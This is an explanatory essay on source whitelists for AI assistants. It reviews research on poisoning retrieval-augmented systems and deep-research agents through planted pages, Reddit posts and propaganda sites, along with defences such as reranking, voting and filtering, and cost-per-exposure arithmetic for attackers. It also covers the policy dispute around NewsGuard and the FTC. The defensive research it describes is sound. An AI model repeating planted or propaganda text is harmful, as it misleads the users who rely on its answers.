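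Four of the 34 answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or tied it to known disinformation, but about a third presented the Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports", which is a poor description of a propaganda site contradicting all other sources. A post in the AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter was harsher about one of the same models, reporting that GPT-4o would often cite Pravda content unless something prevented it.

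The two explanations overlap more than the study's title suggests. A propagandist who invents an event creates a subject that no reliable page covers yet, and can fill that gap at once. The researchers acknowledge that people can create data voids artificially. According to an article in Lawfare, a story usually saturates fringe outlets first, and AI systems then pick up its distinctive terms from those outlets. So the study is good evidence that volume alone doesn't sway chatbots on well-covered subjects, but weaker evidence that nobody is manipulating them on obscure ones. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) also discusses hostile states that target data voids, and reports Russian state-attributed content in 18 per cent of chatbots' answers to 300 queries.

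Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, found the same pattern in a working paper that NPR cites. AI tools gave inaccurate information more often where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. If so, the best remedy is to publish something reliable on the subject, and a single page may be enough. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* analysed 2,268 responses from four leading models to 63 fabrications. The models rejected 93 per cent of the fabrications that a certified fact-checker had already debunked, and 76 per cent of the rest. Only 3 per cent of responses repeated a fabrication outright, but another 16 per cent would have left a reader unable to tell whether it was true. The models tended to echo the fact-checkers' wording, which suggests that they had learned from the articles in training. Fact-checkers may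 also pick better-known fabrications, which models might reject more easily anyway.

Open retrieval is weakest in a data void. A strict whitelist might return nothing on an invented event, and the assistant could then say that it had found no reliable report. An open search returns the planted page, and the accuracy of the answer then depends on whether the model detects that no other source confirms it. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) points out that state media stay free to read, so other outlets' paywalls and crawler blocks may widen these voids.

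### Weighting sources by reliability

Developers need not leave all the weighing to the model. They can build it into the ranking, as Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, did with a multiplication like RAGShield's:

score = similarity × λ(source)

Similarity measures how closely a document matches the question, and λ is the reliability weight for its type of source. The weights are 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for organisations' reports, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user-generated content, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text.

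A whitelist is the extreme case of this formula, with λ at 1 for every listed source and 0 for everything else. With intermediate weights, the effect of a low rating depends on what other sources cover the subject. A blog post outranks a peer-reviewed paper only if its similarity is at least 1.9 times as high (0.95 divided by 0.50), which will seldom happen when the paper is on the same subject. When no paper, agency or newspaper has covered the subject, the blog post reaches the assistant. Supporters of open retrieval want this for honest blogs, but it also means the weights offer the least protection in a data void.

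The experiment used 120 health documents, ten of which contained misleading medical claims written to match the test questions. For each of ten questions, the system took the 15 most similar documents, applied the weights and kept the top five. The share of retrieved documents that were relevant rose from 0.48 to 0.72. The adversarial share fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, or from 16 to 14 of the 50 results across all ten questions.

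Exposure fell on four questions, stayed the same on four and rose on two. On the two that got worse, the reranking apparently pushed down harmless documents from low-rated sources, which let planted ones move up. When an attacker falsely labeled a planted document as coming from a better type of source, the weights were less effective at suppressing it. Ten questions are too few for firm conclusions, and Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon did no significance tests.

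The choice of weights also matters. With a narrow gap between the weights of the best and worst sources, relevance on four of the questions improved from 0.50 to 0.55. With the original, wider gap it reached 0.80, and widening the gap further brought no further improvement. The weights are the designers' assumptions about health sources, and an unknown source gets a lower weight than a forum post. An honest new website would therefore start near the bottom, as it did under TrustRank, but an assistant could still find it.

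### Putting the passages to a vote

Cross-checking can also work without rating sources. An ordinary assistant reads all its passages together, so a single persuasive falsehood can affect the whole answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed RobustRAG, a system in which the model answers the question separately from each passage or small group of passages. The system then combines these answers in something like a vote, so a planted passage can influence only one of the answers being combined.

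Suppose an assistant retrieves ten passages and chooses the answer with the most support among them. Seven support the true answer, and three don't address the question. An attacker then plants passages that support a false answer, and each one displaces a passage that supported the true answer. With three planted passages, the true answer still wins by four votes to three, but a fourth would reverse the result. If the assistant had retrieved only four passages, all supporting the true answer, it could tolerate one planted passage, with a vote of three to one, but two would produce a tie.

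In general, if s passages support the true answer before the attack and the attacker plants p, the true answer prevails as long as s − p is greater than p, so the assistant can withstand fewer than s/2 planted passages. To withstand the five that PoisonedRAG planted for each question, it would need at least 11 supporting passages. The rule holds only if the other passages stay neutral. If the three neutral passages in the first example had instead supported the false answer, the assistant could tolerate only one planted passage.

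Searching more broadly can make an answer harder to manipulate. Four unanimous passages from approved sources look more convincing than seven agreeing passages out of ten from the open web, but they withstand less tampering. A whitelist is meant to keep p low, while an open search is meant to keep s high. Which does better depends on how easily an attacker can publish and how many honest pages exist.

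Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from the separate answers, counts how many answers contain each keyword, discards the rare ones and has the model write a final answer from the rest. Another version, for longer texts, has the model read each passage separately and adds up the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. Each passage can add at most 1 to a word's total, which limits its influence on the result.

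The advantage of this design is that, for some questions, Xiang and colleagues can prove the answer will stay correct whatever the attacker writes, provided the number of planted passages stays under a set limit. They focused on the case of one planted passage among ten. On a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71 per cent correctly when nobody attacked it, and they could guarantee a correct answer for 38 per cent. An ordinary system answered 69 per cent correctly and allowed no guarantee. In trials of attacks, RobustRAG cut the attackers' success rate from over 90 to roughly 10 per cent. The models were GPT-3.5 and two small open ones, all far weaker than those that assistants use now.

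Voting takes a lot of computation and works poorly for some questions. If one passage names a film's director and another gives the director's birthplace, a model that reads them separately can't determine where the director was born. Putting more passages in each group would help, but it would leave fewer votes and therefore less protection.

### When ten pages are one witness

A vote counts passages, but the number of independent sources behind them is what matters. Newspapers routinely reprint the same agency report, and if the report is wrong, every copy adds a vote for the error. If four of the seven supporting passages in the earlier example are copies of one agency report and the other three are independent, the correct answer has only four independent sources. By the same arithmetic, an assistant that counted sources instead of passages could tolerate only one planted source, not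 three.

Propagandists can easily produce copies of the same material. The Pravda sites publish nothing original, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), so ten of them agreeing is no stronger evidence than one. Brandon Stewart, a sociologist at Princeton, describes a similar problem with state-coordinated content in AI training data. He says in UC San Diego's *Governments may shape what AI chatbots say* that the same phrasing moves through newspapers, apps and reposts until it looks like part of the wider information environment.

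A system that counts how many sources agree could group copies of a story and count each origin once. Near-identical wording is easy to detect, but an AI model can rewrite a story a hundred ways. To recognise those versions as one source, the system needs information about who runs the sites, which is also needed to compile a whitelist.

### Filtering what the search returns

Other defences inspect each passage before the model uses it. *TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) places up to three filters between the search and the answer. The first groups the retrieved passages by meaning, using a different model from the one that found them, and keeps the largest group. The second discards any passage whose opening nearly repeats the user's question, as PoisonedRAG's planted texts typically do. The third has a language model answer the question without the passages, then drops those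 that clearly contradict its answer, unless they contain evidence of a genuine update.

The system gave these results with five planted texts per question and the recommended settings. HotpotQA is a set of questions that each require facts from more than one passage.

| Question set | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, TRIS | Correct answers, no attack | Correct answers, attacked with TRIS |
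|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 67% | 3% | 76% | 74% |
| HotpotQA | 87% | 14% | 74% | 58% |
| MS MARCO | 64% | 4% | 82% | 76% |

On Natural Questions, the second filter achieved nearly all of this by itself, but an attacker can get around it by rewording the question. When the researchers reworded the questions, that filter caught almost nothing and the attack succeeded 32 per cent of the time. Running the third filter on every question cut the attack's success rate to 15 per cent and raised correct answers from 43 to 61 per cent, but added 16 to 19 seconds to each question. Few people would wait that long for an ordinary search, though the delay might be acceptable for a medical or legal one.

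The third filter also helps only when the model's training data covered the subject. On ten questions about events after the model's training, the filter could not assess any passages. It did no harm, because it keeps passages it can't assess, but recent events are the main reason for an assistant to search. The researchers used GPT-3.5-turbo. A current model would probably detect more contradictions, but its training data still wouldn't include yesterday's news.

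The filters worked better when they had more passages to compare. The attack succeeded at least 85 per cent of the time when the system retrieved only five passages, but between 3 and 4 per cent of the time when it retrieved ten or more. Unlike a vote, the filters also stayed effective with as many as 20 planted texts, although that test used just 25 questions. In small tests with better settings, RobustRAG roughly matched TRIS on Natural Questions and beat it on HotpotQA, but it needed more than 30 language model calls per question, while the lightest version of TRIS needed one.

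Many systems already contain another partial defence, a reranker. It processes the question and each passage together, so it tends to detect when someone has awkwardly pasted a question into a text. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that a reranker trained only on ordinary documents cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 73 to 35 per cent, and that of one version of CorruptRAG from 86 to 3 per cent. They then designed an attack around the kind of writing that rerankers favour, and it worked well even with a single planted document. This is the arms race that Patil warned of, and defenders have no obvious way to end it by checking passages more carefully.

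They can at least learn from attacks that succeed. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that starts from a wrong answer reported by a user. It reruns the question with successive batches of documents to find which ones reproduce the error, then scores each suspect document on how well it matches the question and how strongly it pushes the model towards the wrong answer. The tool identified planted texts accurately across 15 kinds of attack, including some designed to evade it. But someone has to notice the error first, and a user asking about an unfamiliar subject is unlikely to.

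### Labels and preferences for readers

Readers can do some of the weighing themselves if they know who is behind a citation. NewsGuard's scores now appear in ChatGPT and Gemini, but through NewsGuard's browser extension, not as a feature built by OpenAI or Google. When ChatGPT cited the Russian state news agency TASS about Ukrainian border crossings, the extension showed TASS's score of 15 out of 100 with the warning "proceed with maximum caution". The extension covers more than 13,000 sites and costs $4.95 a month, according to NewsGuard, so it mostly reaches people who already care enough about sources to pay.

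A label can rate only a source that the assistant cites. According to NPR, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. Most of those claims had no citation at all. Warnings within an answer can come too late, as Meta AI's caveat about Le Point did. Wack doubted that a warning helps much if readers must first scroll through several repetitions of the falsehood. Caulfield advises asking the chatbot to try again and look at the evidence and the sources, which he says usually produces a better answer.

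User-preferred sources, such as those in ChatGPT's deep research, go further because they change what the assistant retrieves. Publishers have begun to compete for places on readers' lists. Axios' *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* (2024), for example, now carries a button for making Axios a preferred source on Google. Someone who prefers a propaganda site will get more propaganda. Most people will probably never change the default, so the developer's weighting will still determine what they see.

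### What developers tell their models

Developers do give their models general rules for weighing sources. In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI tells the assistant to "focus on evidence-based information from reliable sources" and to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. The company pointed to the quoted line when NPR asked about the test. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be appropriately sceptical of content from low-quality or unreliable websites, but allows it to trust a well-established tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault. To guard against prompt injection, both companies also tell their models to treat instructions inside a fetched page as information, not commands.

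These rules let the model decide which sources are reliable. Claude or ChatGPT can therefore use a local newspaper that no rating firm has heard of, or discount a government's own account of its war. But the rules give little guidance in the hardest cases. "Scientific support" is a useful standard for a question about vaccines, but it doesn't settle who shelled a monastery. An Anthropic spokesperson told NPR that Claude is designed to note when claims are disputed and when sources may have a particular viewpoint. Claude's failures in NPR's test show that a model can have such instructions and still misjudge a source. A publisher that an assistant passes over also can't check a list to find out why.

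## The case against giving anyone control of the list

Some opponents of whitelists would object even to a published list, because they worry less about outsiders who plant text than about whoever decides which publishers count. An outsider has to get a planted page into the results one question at a time, and other pages may contradict it, while whoever controls the list affects every question at once. An assistant's citations don't show readers which sources it was barred from fetching, so readers have little occasion to object. If the approved sources share a mistake, nothing the assistant can read will correct it. As more people come to rely on the assistant, governments, companies and political movements have more to gain from controlling its list.

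### Mill on suppressed opinions

The philosophical basis for this worry is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which argues against suppressing any opinion, however few people hold it. Mill gives four reasons. The opinion may be true, and people who suppress it assume that they can't be wrong. If it is mostly false, it may still contain some truth that the prevailing opinion lacks. Even if the prevailing opinion is wholly true, people who never hear it challenged will hold it as a prejudice, without knowing the grounds for it. In time they will also stop understanding what it means. Mill still thinks people can rely on a belief that has survived attempts to refute it, as long as everyone remains free to try again.

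Mill's last two reasons apply to whitelists because they concern the audience, not the speaker. A whitelist doesn't silence speakers in the ordinary sense, since a newsletter that NewsGuard scores at 40 can still publish and anyone who knows its address can read it. Editors and librarians have always chosen what to carry, too. But Mill thought people should hear opposing arguments from those who believe them, not only from their own teachers. Someone who asks a whitelisted assistant about a disputed policy may get one side only as its critics describe it, or not at all. That matters a good deal unless the person also reads elsewhere.

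Mill's reasons are also stronger where sincere people disagree, for instance about whether affirmative action is fair. They give little support for including the "Boston Times", the Russian front that posed as a local newspaper, because its operators were inventing events rather than defending an opinion they held. A follower of Mill could accept a list that excluded only impostors, but would object if it also excluded sincere publishers.

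### When approved sources are wrong together

Mill's first reason has a statistical counterpart. Approved newspapers reprint agency reports too, so they can all make the same mistake. Suppose an assistant may use five approved newspapers, and each gets one story in twenty wrong. If their mistakes are independent, all five will be wrong about the same story only once in 3.2 million stories (20⁵). Now suppose that a fifth of each paper's mistakes come from something all five rely on, such as a news agency or a government briefing. All five will then be wrong about the same story about once in a hundred stories (1/20 × 1/5). Approving five more newspapers that rely on the same source does not lower that figure.

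Vetting may make the problem worse, since a rater who applies one set of criteria will tend to approve publishers with similar habits and contacts. A vote among passages, as in RobustRAG, doesn't help because all the passages support the wrong answer.

In *Abolish source blacklists*, Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and is now one of its chief critics, names stories that conservative and new media outlets reported first and mainstream ones accepted only later. One is about a laptop that had belonged to Hunter Biden, Joe Biden's son. The New York Post, which Wikipedia's editors class as generally unreliable, published the story in October 2020. Two approved sources, the New York Times and the Washington Post, confirmed in 2022 that some of the emails from the laptop were authentic. That was about 17 months later and after the election in which the story mattered most. Another of Sanger's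 examples, the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, is less clear. Mainstream outlets came to treat it as possible, but the origin of the virus is still in dispute.

In all of Sanger's examples, he thinks the disfavoured outlets were right. A fair test would take every story on which they contradicted the approved outlets and count how often each side was right. Sanger gives no such count, so his examples show that the approved outlets sometimes make the same mistake, but not how often an assistant would gain by using the excluded ones.

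### Sanger's remedy and DiResta's reply

Sanger criticises Wikipedia's perennial sources list, where editors record how reliable they judge frequently debated sources to be. He says that editors treat the list as binding while denying that it is policy. Besides the missing facts, he objects that opinions from disfavoured outlets disappear from articles on current politics, that the list treats important religious sources as unreliable, and that most conservatives who worked on political topics have left in disgust. If he is right about the departures, a narrower group of people now rates the sources.

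Sanger would move the list to a page belonging to the editor who first proposed it, and have everyone stop linking to it. Editors could then cite many more sources, as long as they attributed controversial views to whoever held them. They would also reconsider their earlier verdicts on individual outlets. Sanger has also proposed that Wikipedia allow competing articles on the same subject, each written from a declared viewpoint. In that case he would keep the list, but only for articles written from the viewpoint he calls "GASP" (globalist, academic, secular, progressive).

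An assistant could name the outlet behind each disputed claim or let users choose among lists. Naming the outlet works well when readers know its leanings, but badly when someone impersonates it. When Meta AI credited a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the magazine Le Point, the attribution made the story more believable.

In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, argues that the campaign against Wikipedia's list is really aimed at standards of evidence. People who believe that vaccines cause autism or that Donald Trump won the 2020 election can't find credible institutions that agree with them, she says, so they attack the rule that requires credible sources. She points to Republican politicians who demanded the names of Wikipedia's volunteer arbitrators, and to Grokipedia, Elon Musk's AI-written encyclopedia. According to an analysis by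 Hal Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis at Cornell Tech, Grokipedia cites the white nationalist forum Stormfront 42 times, and 85.3 per cent of its pages on controversial subjects cite sources that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable, against 53 per cent on Wikipedia.

If the second percentage is right and more than half of Wikipedia's controversial articles cite such sources, the list can't be the strict ban Sanger describes. But the comparison relies on Wikipedia's ratings, so it won't persuade anyone who already rejects them. Even if DiResta is right about the campaigners' motives, the list might still keep out some true reports.

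DiResta's argument about procedure is stronger. Anyone can read Wikipedia's rules, dispute an article in public and offer counter-evidence to human editors. When Grokipedia published a false claim about her former team at the Stanford Internet Observatory, she could only flag it to a chatbot, and the correction took about two weeks. A developer's unpublished whitelist wouldn't meet that standard of openness to challenge either, so her defence of Wikipedia's list doesn't cover it.

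DiResta also spent a few hours using the AI search tool on Truth Social, Trump's social network. It drew on sources that suit one political camp, citing almost nothing except Just the News, Fox News, the Epoch Times and the Washington Times. Yet it answered that the 2020 election had not been stolen, because the Fox articles it relied on acknowledged this. She half-seriously advises companies to send their correction requests to Fox, since an error that Fox fixes may also disappear from the tool's answers. Outsiders can therefore sometimes correct a closed set of sources, but only by persuading one of the outlets in it.

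### What users of NewsGuard AI couldn't see

The Washington Free Beacon's *A Media Watchdog Released An AI ‘Fact-Checker.’* describes the conservative news site's test of NewsGuard AI in the week it launched in June 2026. The site asked the chatbot how many sexes there are. The chatbot called the two-sex framework "overly simplistic" and cited no article defending it. Its sources included a personal essay in the Huffington Post, which NewsGuard scores at 87.5 out of 100. It didn't cite a Wall Street Journal opinion piece in which two biologists argue that sex is "functionally binary", although the Journal scores 100. Claude gave two as the standard biological answer to the same question, with some qualifications.

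The Free Beacon found other answers on gender and affirmative action similarly one-sided. It also reported factual errors, including a wrong date for one of its articles and an answer that confused the head of a civil rights group with a sociologist who has the same surname.

Matt Skibinski, NewsGuard's chief operating officer, told the Free Beacon that the chatbot did much better on factual questions than general-purpose models in the company's own testing, but that he didn't want to suggest it was perfect. He said a paywall might have kept it from reaching the Journal article. He also said no AI company had licensed NewsGuard's ratings of domestic news sites. The only product AI companies had bought excludes state-run media, a much narrower form of control than opponents fear.

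The Free Beacon doesn't say how many questions it asked, and it describes fewer than ten answers, mostly on subjects where a conservative outlet would expect to disagree. It has a stake in how much weight conservative sources receive, but apparently no grievance about its own score. A RealClearMarkets (2026) opinion piece defending NewsGuard's right to publish its ratings says that NewsGuard rates the Free Beacon highly.

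The whitelist explains little of what the trial found. The Journal was on the list, and any chatbot can confuse two people with the same surname. The trial is better evidence that users can't see what an answer leaves out. Someone who read the answer about sex wouldn't have learned that the Journal article existed, let alone whether a rating, a paywall or the search ranking had kept it out. Even Skibinski suggested the paywall only as a possible reason.

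Assistants that search the open web can hide information just as well as those restricted to a whitelist. Fox News asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for the latest major developments involving Graham Platner, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Maine. None of the three described the old Reddit posts that Fox had reported on that week, though another assistant, Grok, credited the story. This was a single question, and Fox was complaining about neglect of its own reporting. Claude had evidently not excluded Fox, since it cited an older Fox article. Abolishing whitelists would not end this kind of selection, and there would be no list to inspect.

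### A regulator and a rating firm

A government can control a private list without running it by making the list expensive to maintain or by stopping others from using it. NewsGuard accuses the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, of doing both.

On 20 May 2025 the FTC sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, an order for documents similar to a subpoena. It had 31 parts and went back to January 2018, the year the firm was founded. According to NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), it covered the firm's ratings, methods, customers and reporters' notes. The legal costs were nearly 30 per cent of NewsGuard's revenue from its "brand safety" service, which advertisers use to avoid disreputable sites.

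The FTC imposed the second measure in September 2025, when it gave final approval to the advertising group Omnicom's $13.5 billion purchase of its rival Interpublic. According to the FTC (2025), the order stops Omnicom from denying advertising to publishers over their political or ideological viewpoint unless an individual advertiser asks it to. The final text counts judgements about "the veracity of news reporting" and "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" as viewpoints, which covers most of what NewsGuard sells. The FTC added that definition after several commenters complained that the first draft might not work. Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster unhappy with its low NewsGuard rating, was one of them, and so helped to tighten a government restriction on using such ratings.

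Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, rejects the accusation of retaliation. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, he says the FTC is investigating whether advertisers and ad agencies agreed to use shared lists to withhold advertising from certain publishers, which could be an illegal boycott. The demand sent to NewsGuard was one of 17 still outstanding. By January 2026 the firm had handed over 41,183 pages, and FTC staff had narrowed the remaining requests. The Omnicom order names no rating firm. Ferguson also argues that NewsGuard had not changed anything it published, so the demand had not suppressed its speech.

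NewsGuard relies heavily on Ferguson's earlier statements. In November 2024, while still an ordinary commissioner, he wrote that the firm had "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. A month later he complained that NewsGuard seemed to give major left-leaning outlets "a free pass". The firm also cites Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog that received a similar demand on the same day. A federal judge blocked that demand in August 2025, calling the case "a straightforward First Amendment violation", and the FTC appealed.

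NewsGuard sued the FTC on 6 February 2026. The FTC called its accusations "untethered from both law and fact" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In April the agency announced settlements with three more advertising groups, Dentsu, Publicis and WPP. According to MediaPost, the settlements bar the groups from using blacklists or whitelists to choose between publishers, except lists made at a particular client's express direction. The FTC then withdrew its demand for NewsGuard's documents, saying the settlements had resolved the matter. It later announced a similar proposed order for Havas, which would extend the restrictions to the last of the industry's "Big Six".

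The courts have not yet decided who is right. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that Judge Dabney Friedrich refused a preliminary injunction because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, but left the firm free to ask again. NewsGuard appealed, arguing in a brief summarised in MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026) that the financial burden is itself a restriction on speech. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the appeal judges also questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about harm at the 6 October hearing. No ruling had emerged by early December 2026.

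The FTC worries that a publisher could lose its income if a few large agencies all relied on the same ratings. NewsGuard worries that a government able to decide which ratings those agencies may use can also decide which rating firms survive. These orders bind advertising groups, not AI developers, but a developer that relied on a single rating firm would depend on that firm's ability to withstand the same pressure.

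The FTC has also turned to AI answers, with a draft policy statement on AI accuracy that was open for comment in July 2026. In *unfair and deceptive*, a collection of posts on the blog Techdirt, Masnick and Bode fiercely criticize the agency and predict that it will use the policy to punish answers it considers too "woke".

### A list kept by the state

China's national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, keeps a list of the organisations whose news reports other websites may republish. The October 2021 edition had 1,358 entries, roughly four times as many as the one before it, but it dropped Caixin, a business news group known for its investigations. Caixin could still publish on its own site, but it lost the audience that read its stories on the large news portals. An unlisted publisher would face a similar loss under a whitelist for AI assistants.

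The list was written to govern the republication of news, and Chinese assistants are not necessarily required to retrieve from it. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and to use training data from lawful sources, but they don't require assistants to retrieve only from the list. The measures leave news publishing to separate rules, so the list might apply to an assistant that reproduced news reports.

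DeepSeek's behaviour also suggests that no such limit applies in practice. Its answer about the Taiwanese petition cited Russia's Sputnik, which isn't on the official list of Chinese organisations. One citation doesn't rule out a limit, since DeepSeek may have broken it. But together with Chinese chatbots' frequent refusals to discuss sensitive subjects, it suggests that Beijing controls assistants mainly by restricting what they may say rather than which sources they may read.

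### Which lists the objections apply to

Any whitelist, even one that is public, voluntary and fairly compiled, creates a risk of shared error and delays users' access to true reports from unlisted sources. Weighting sources by reliability reduces both problems but doesn't remove them.

Exclusion is invisible mainly when the list is secret. A developer could publish its list with reasons and let publishers appeal. It could also tell users when a search had found relevant pages outside the list, without using those pages in the answer. Users would at least know there was more to read, which would meet part of Mill's concern. The notice would also draw some attention to planted pages, so a developer might reasonably leave known impostors out of it.

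The danger of capture is greatest when everyone depends on one list. If assistants use different lists, or let users switch to the full web as ChatGPT's deep research does, an excluded publisher can reach readers in other ways, and control of any one list is worth less. But competing assistants may offer less protection if they all license their ratings from the same firm. A compulsory list removes the alternatives, even if it is published. Anyone could see that Caixin was missing from China's list, but the portals still couldn't republish its stories.

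## Does a whitelist stop manipulation?

A whitelist usually makes manipulation harder, but it can't prevent it completely, because outsiders can get text onto approved sites by buying space, editing pages or uploading papers. How much harder depends mainly on how easy it is to publish on the least restrictive approved site, and much less on how many bad sites the list leaves out.

### What an attacker pays

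Suppose someone wants an assistant to read a false claim before it answers a particular question. They pay to place a text, and the assistant then has some chance of retrieving it. If the chance is one in two, they have to place two texts on average to have one read. In general:

price per exposure = cost of placing the text ÷ chance that the assistant retrieves it

An attacker with several routes to the assistant will use the easiest one, so making the other routes harder does not make the assistant harder to reach.

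In this invented example, a forum comment costs an attacker $5, including the value of their time, and the assistant has a 0.6 chance of retrieving it. A sponsored article on an approved site costs $500, and the assistant has a 0.05 chance of retrieving it.

| Sources allowed | Forum comment | Sponsored article | Cheapest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole web | $5 ÷ 0.6 = about $8 | $500 ÷ 0.05 = $10,000 | $8 |
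| Approved sites, no forums | excluded | $500 ÷ 0.25 = $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Approved sites and one open forum | about $8 | $2,000 or more | $8 |

Excluding the forums makes an exposure 240 times as expensive. The price stays below $10,000 because the article no longer competes with forum threads for a place among the few pages the assistant reads, so its chance of getting one rises from 0.05 to 0.25. If the list keeps even one forum where the comment does equally well, the attacker still pays $8.

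In the benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, adding correct texts to the collection made the planted ones harder to retrieve and less persuasive. On the Natural Questions collection, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the retriever picked up PoisonedRAG's planted texts fell from 0.96 to 0.48 after the medium expansion and to 0.19 after the large one. A whitelist that removes accurate pages should make planted texts easier to retrieve and more persuasive, unless most of the pages it removes are planted.

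The effect also depends on whether the search engine or the assistant's software applies the list. If the search engine applies it, the top results fill with approved pages that would otherwise have ranked too low to appear, and the sponsored article may be one of them. If the assistant's software instead deletes unapproved pages after the search, nothing replaces them. The article is then no more likely to appear than before, but the assistant has fewer pages to compare it with.

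At $2,000 per exposure, a restaurant would probably give up promoting itself this way, but a government might not. NewsGuard counted 207 false claims from one Russian operation in 2025. At the invented prices, one exposure per claim would cost about $1,700 through forums and $414,000 through sponsored articles. A government could afford the larger sum, though it might spread fewer claims.

The formula also ignores how long a text stays up. Suppose ten people a day ask the question and moderators delete the forum comment after one day. The $5 then buys six exposures at about 83 cents each. A sponsored article that stays up for a year costs $2.74 per exposure when it competes with forums. With the forums excluded, its chance is 0.25, so it gets about 900 exposures at 55 cents each. Excluding the forums would therefore lower the attacker's lowest price per exposure from 83 cents to 55. This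 is an extreme case, since many forum posts survive for years, but it suggests that excluding a well-moderated site may achieve very little.

### Forum posts in deep research reports

Deep research agents can be manipulated even though they send many searches for each question and nobody can predict the wording. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that these searches often lead back to the same few pages, which almost anyone can add to.

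The researchers used 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling a Comcast contract, choosing a dating app or finding Mexican food. They chose topics on which people value other users' advice and manipulation could be profitable, so the results don't describe questions in general. Three research systems with public code (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink) answered the questions using Google results and the small model GPT-4o-mini.

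Between 17 and 23 per cent of the pages these systems retrieved came from eight platforms for user-generated content. Reddit supplied more than half of those pages in every system. Wikipedia, which is prominent in the paper's argument, was one of five platforms that together supplied only 6 to 9 per cent of them.

Each system retrieved at least one user-written page for two or more questions in at least 10 of the 11 question groups. STORM retrieved 163 of these recurring pages. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group comparing products. Someone who alters a recurring page could therefore reach people who word their questions quite differently.

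To measure the effect without putting anything false online, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov altered search results before they reached each system. Whenever a system retrieved the user-written page that appeared most often in a group, their software added about 13 words promoting a product or business that didn't exist. The table shows how often the altered page reached the system, and how often the final report cited that page or named the invented product or business.

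| System | Retrieved altered page | Cited it | Named the invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% |

According to the paper's abstract, 38 to 51 per cent of reports cited the added text. In the detailed results, that range is the share of reports that named the invention in runs where the altered page reached the system. Across all runs, the share was 22 to 37 per cent, which is still high for one sentence on one page.

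The price per mention is more useful than the price per exposure because an attacker cares more about what the assistant writes than about what it reads. At a hypothetical $5 per comment, these rates give a price of $13 to $23 per mention. A whitelist can raise this price by excluding the page, and so can a model that reads the page but is less likely to repeat its claim.

The systems already rejected some kinds of invention more often than others. When the altered page reached them, Co-STORM recommended an invented roadside assistance firm in two thirds of cases and STORM did so every time. Co-STORM recommended an invented cryptocurrency in 30 per cent of cases, and STORM never did. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov suggest that an unknown currency arouses more suspicion. These results come from GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model, and a current one might reject more of the inventions.

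Planted text often still worked when it was a small share of what the systems read. In another test, the systems read whole Reddit threads instead of short search snippets. The added passage was longer, at about 130 words, but made up no more than 4 per cent of the retrieved text. The invention still appeared by name in the reports from 30 to 53 per cent of the runs in which a system had retrieved the passage.

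The two groups of supplement questions produced almost no exposure, because few user-written pages recurred in the search results. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov think official health pages may dominate those results, which fits the idea that a planted text is less effective when it competes with more sources. But after an early draft appeared, moderators of supplement communities on Reddit said people were already trying such attacks on their communities. The researchers then ran 460 questions adapted from those communities, mostly about compounds with little good evidence. The altered text reached Co-STORM in 21.5 per cent of runs, and 10 per cent of all reports recommended a compound that does not exist.

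The researchers couldn't test the attack on commercial products without publishing false text, so they counted citations to user-generated content. OpenAI's deep research cited it 3 times in 748 citations (0.4 per cent), and Gemini's did so 623 times in 5,157 (12.1 per cent). Gemini cited the same YouTube video about cancelling a Comcast service in 19 reports. Either product may also have read user-written pages without citing them, so these counts are minimums. Mochizuki and Noguchi's follow-up study in May 2026 found a similar gap between GPT-5 and Gemini in political answers. OpenAI seems to have blocked much of the easiest route for manipulation without announcing a whitelist.

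### Blocking eight platforms

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov also tested a source rule by blocking all eight platforms in Co-STORM and running the 176 questions again. The average number of pages retrieved per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and the average number of citations per report fell from 14.9 to 12.9. An AI model graded the reports for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the average score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. A measure of how much the sources differed from one another fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

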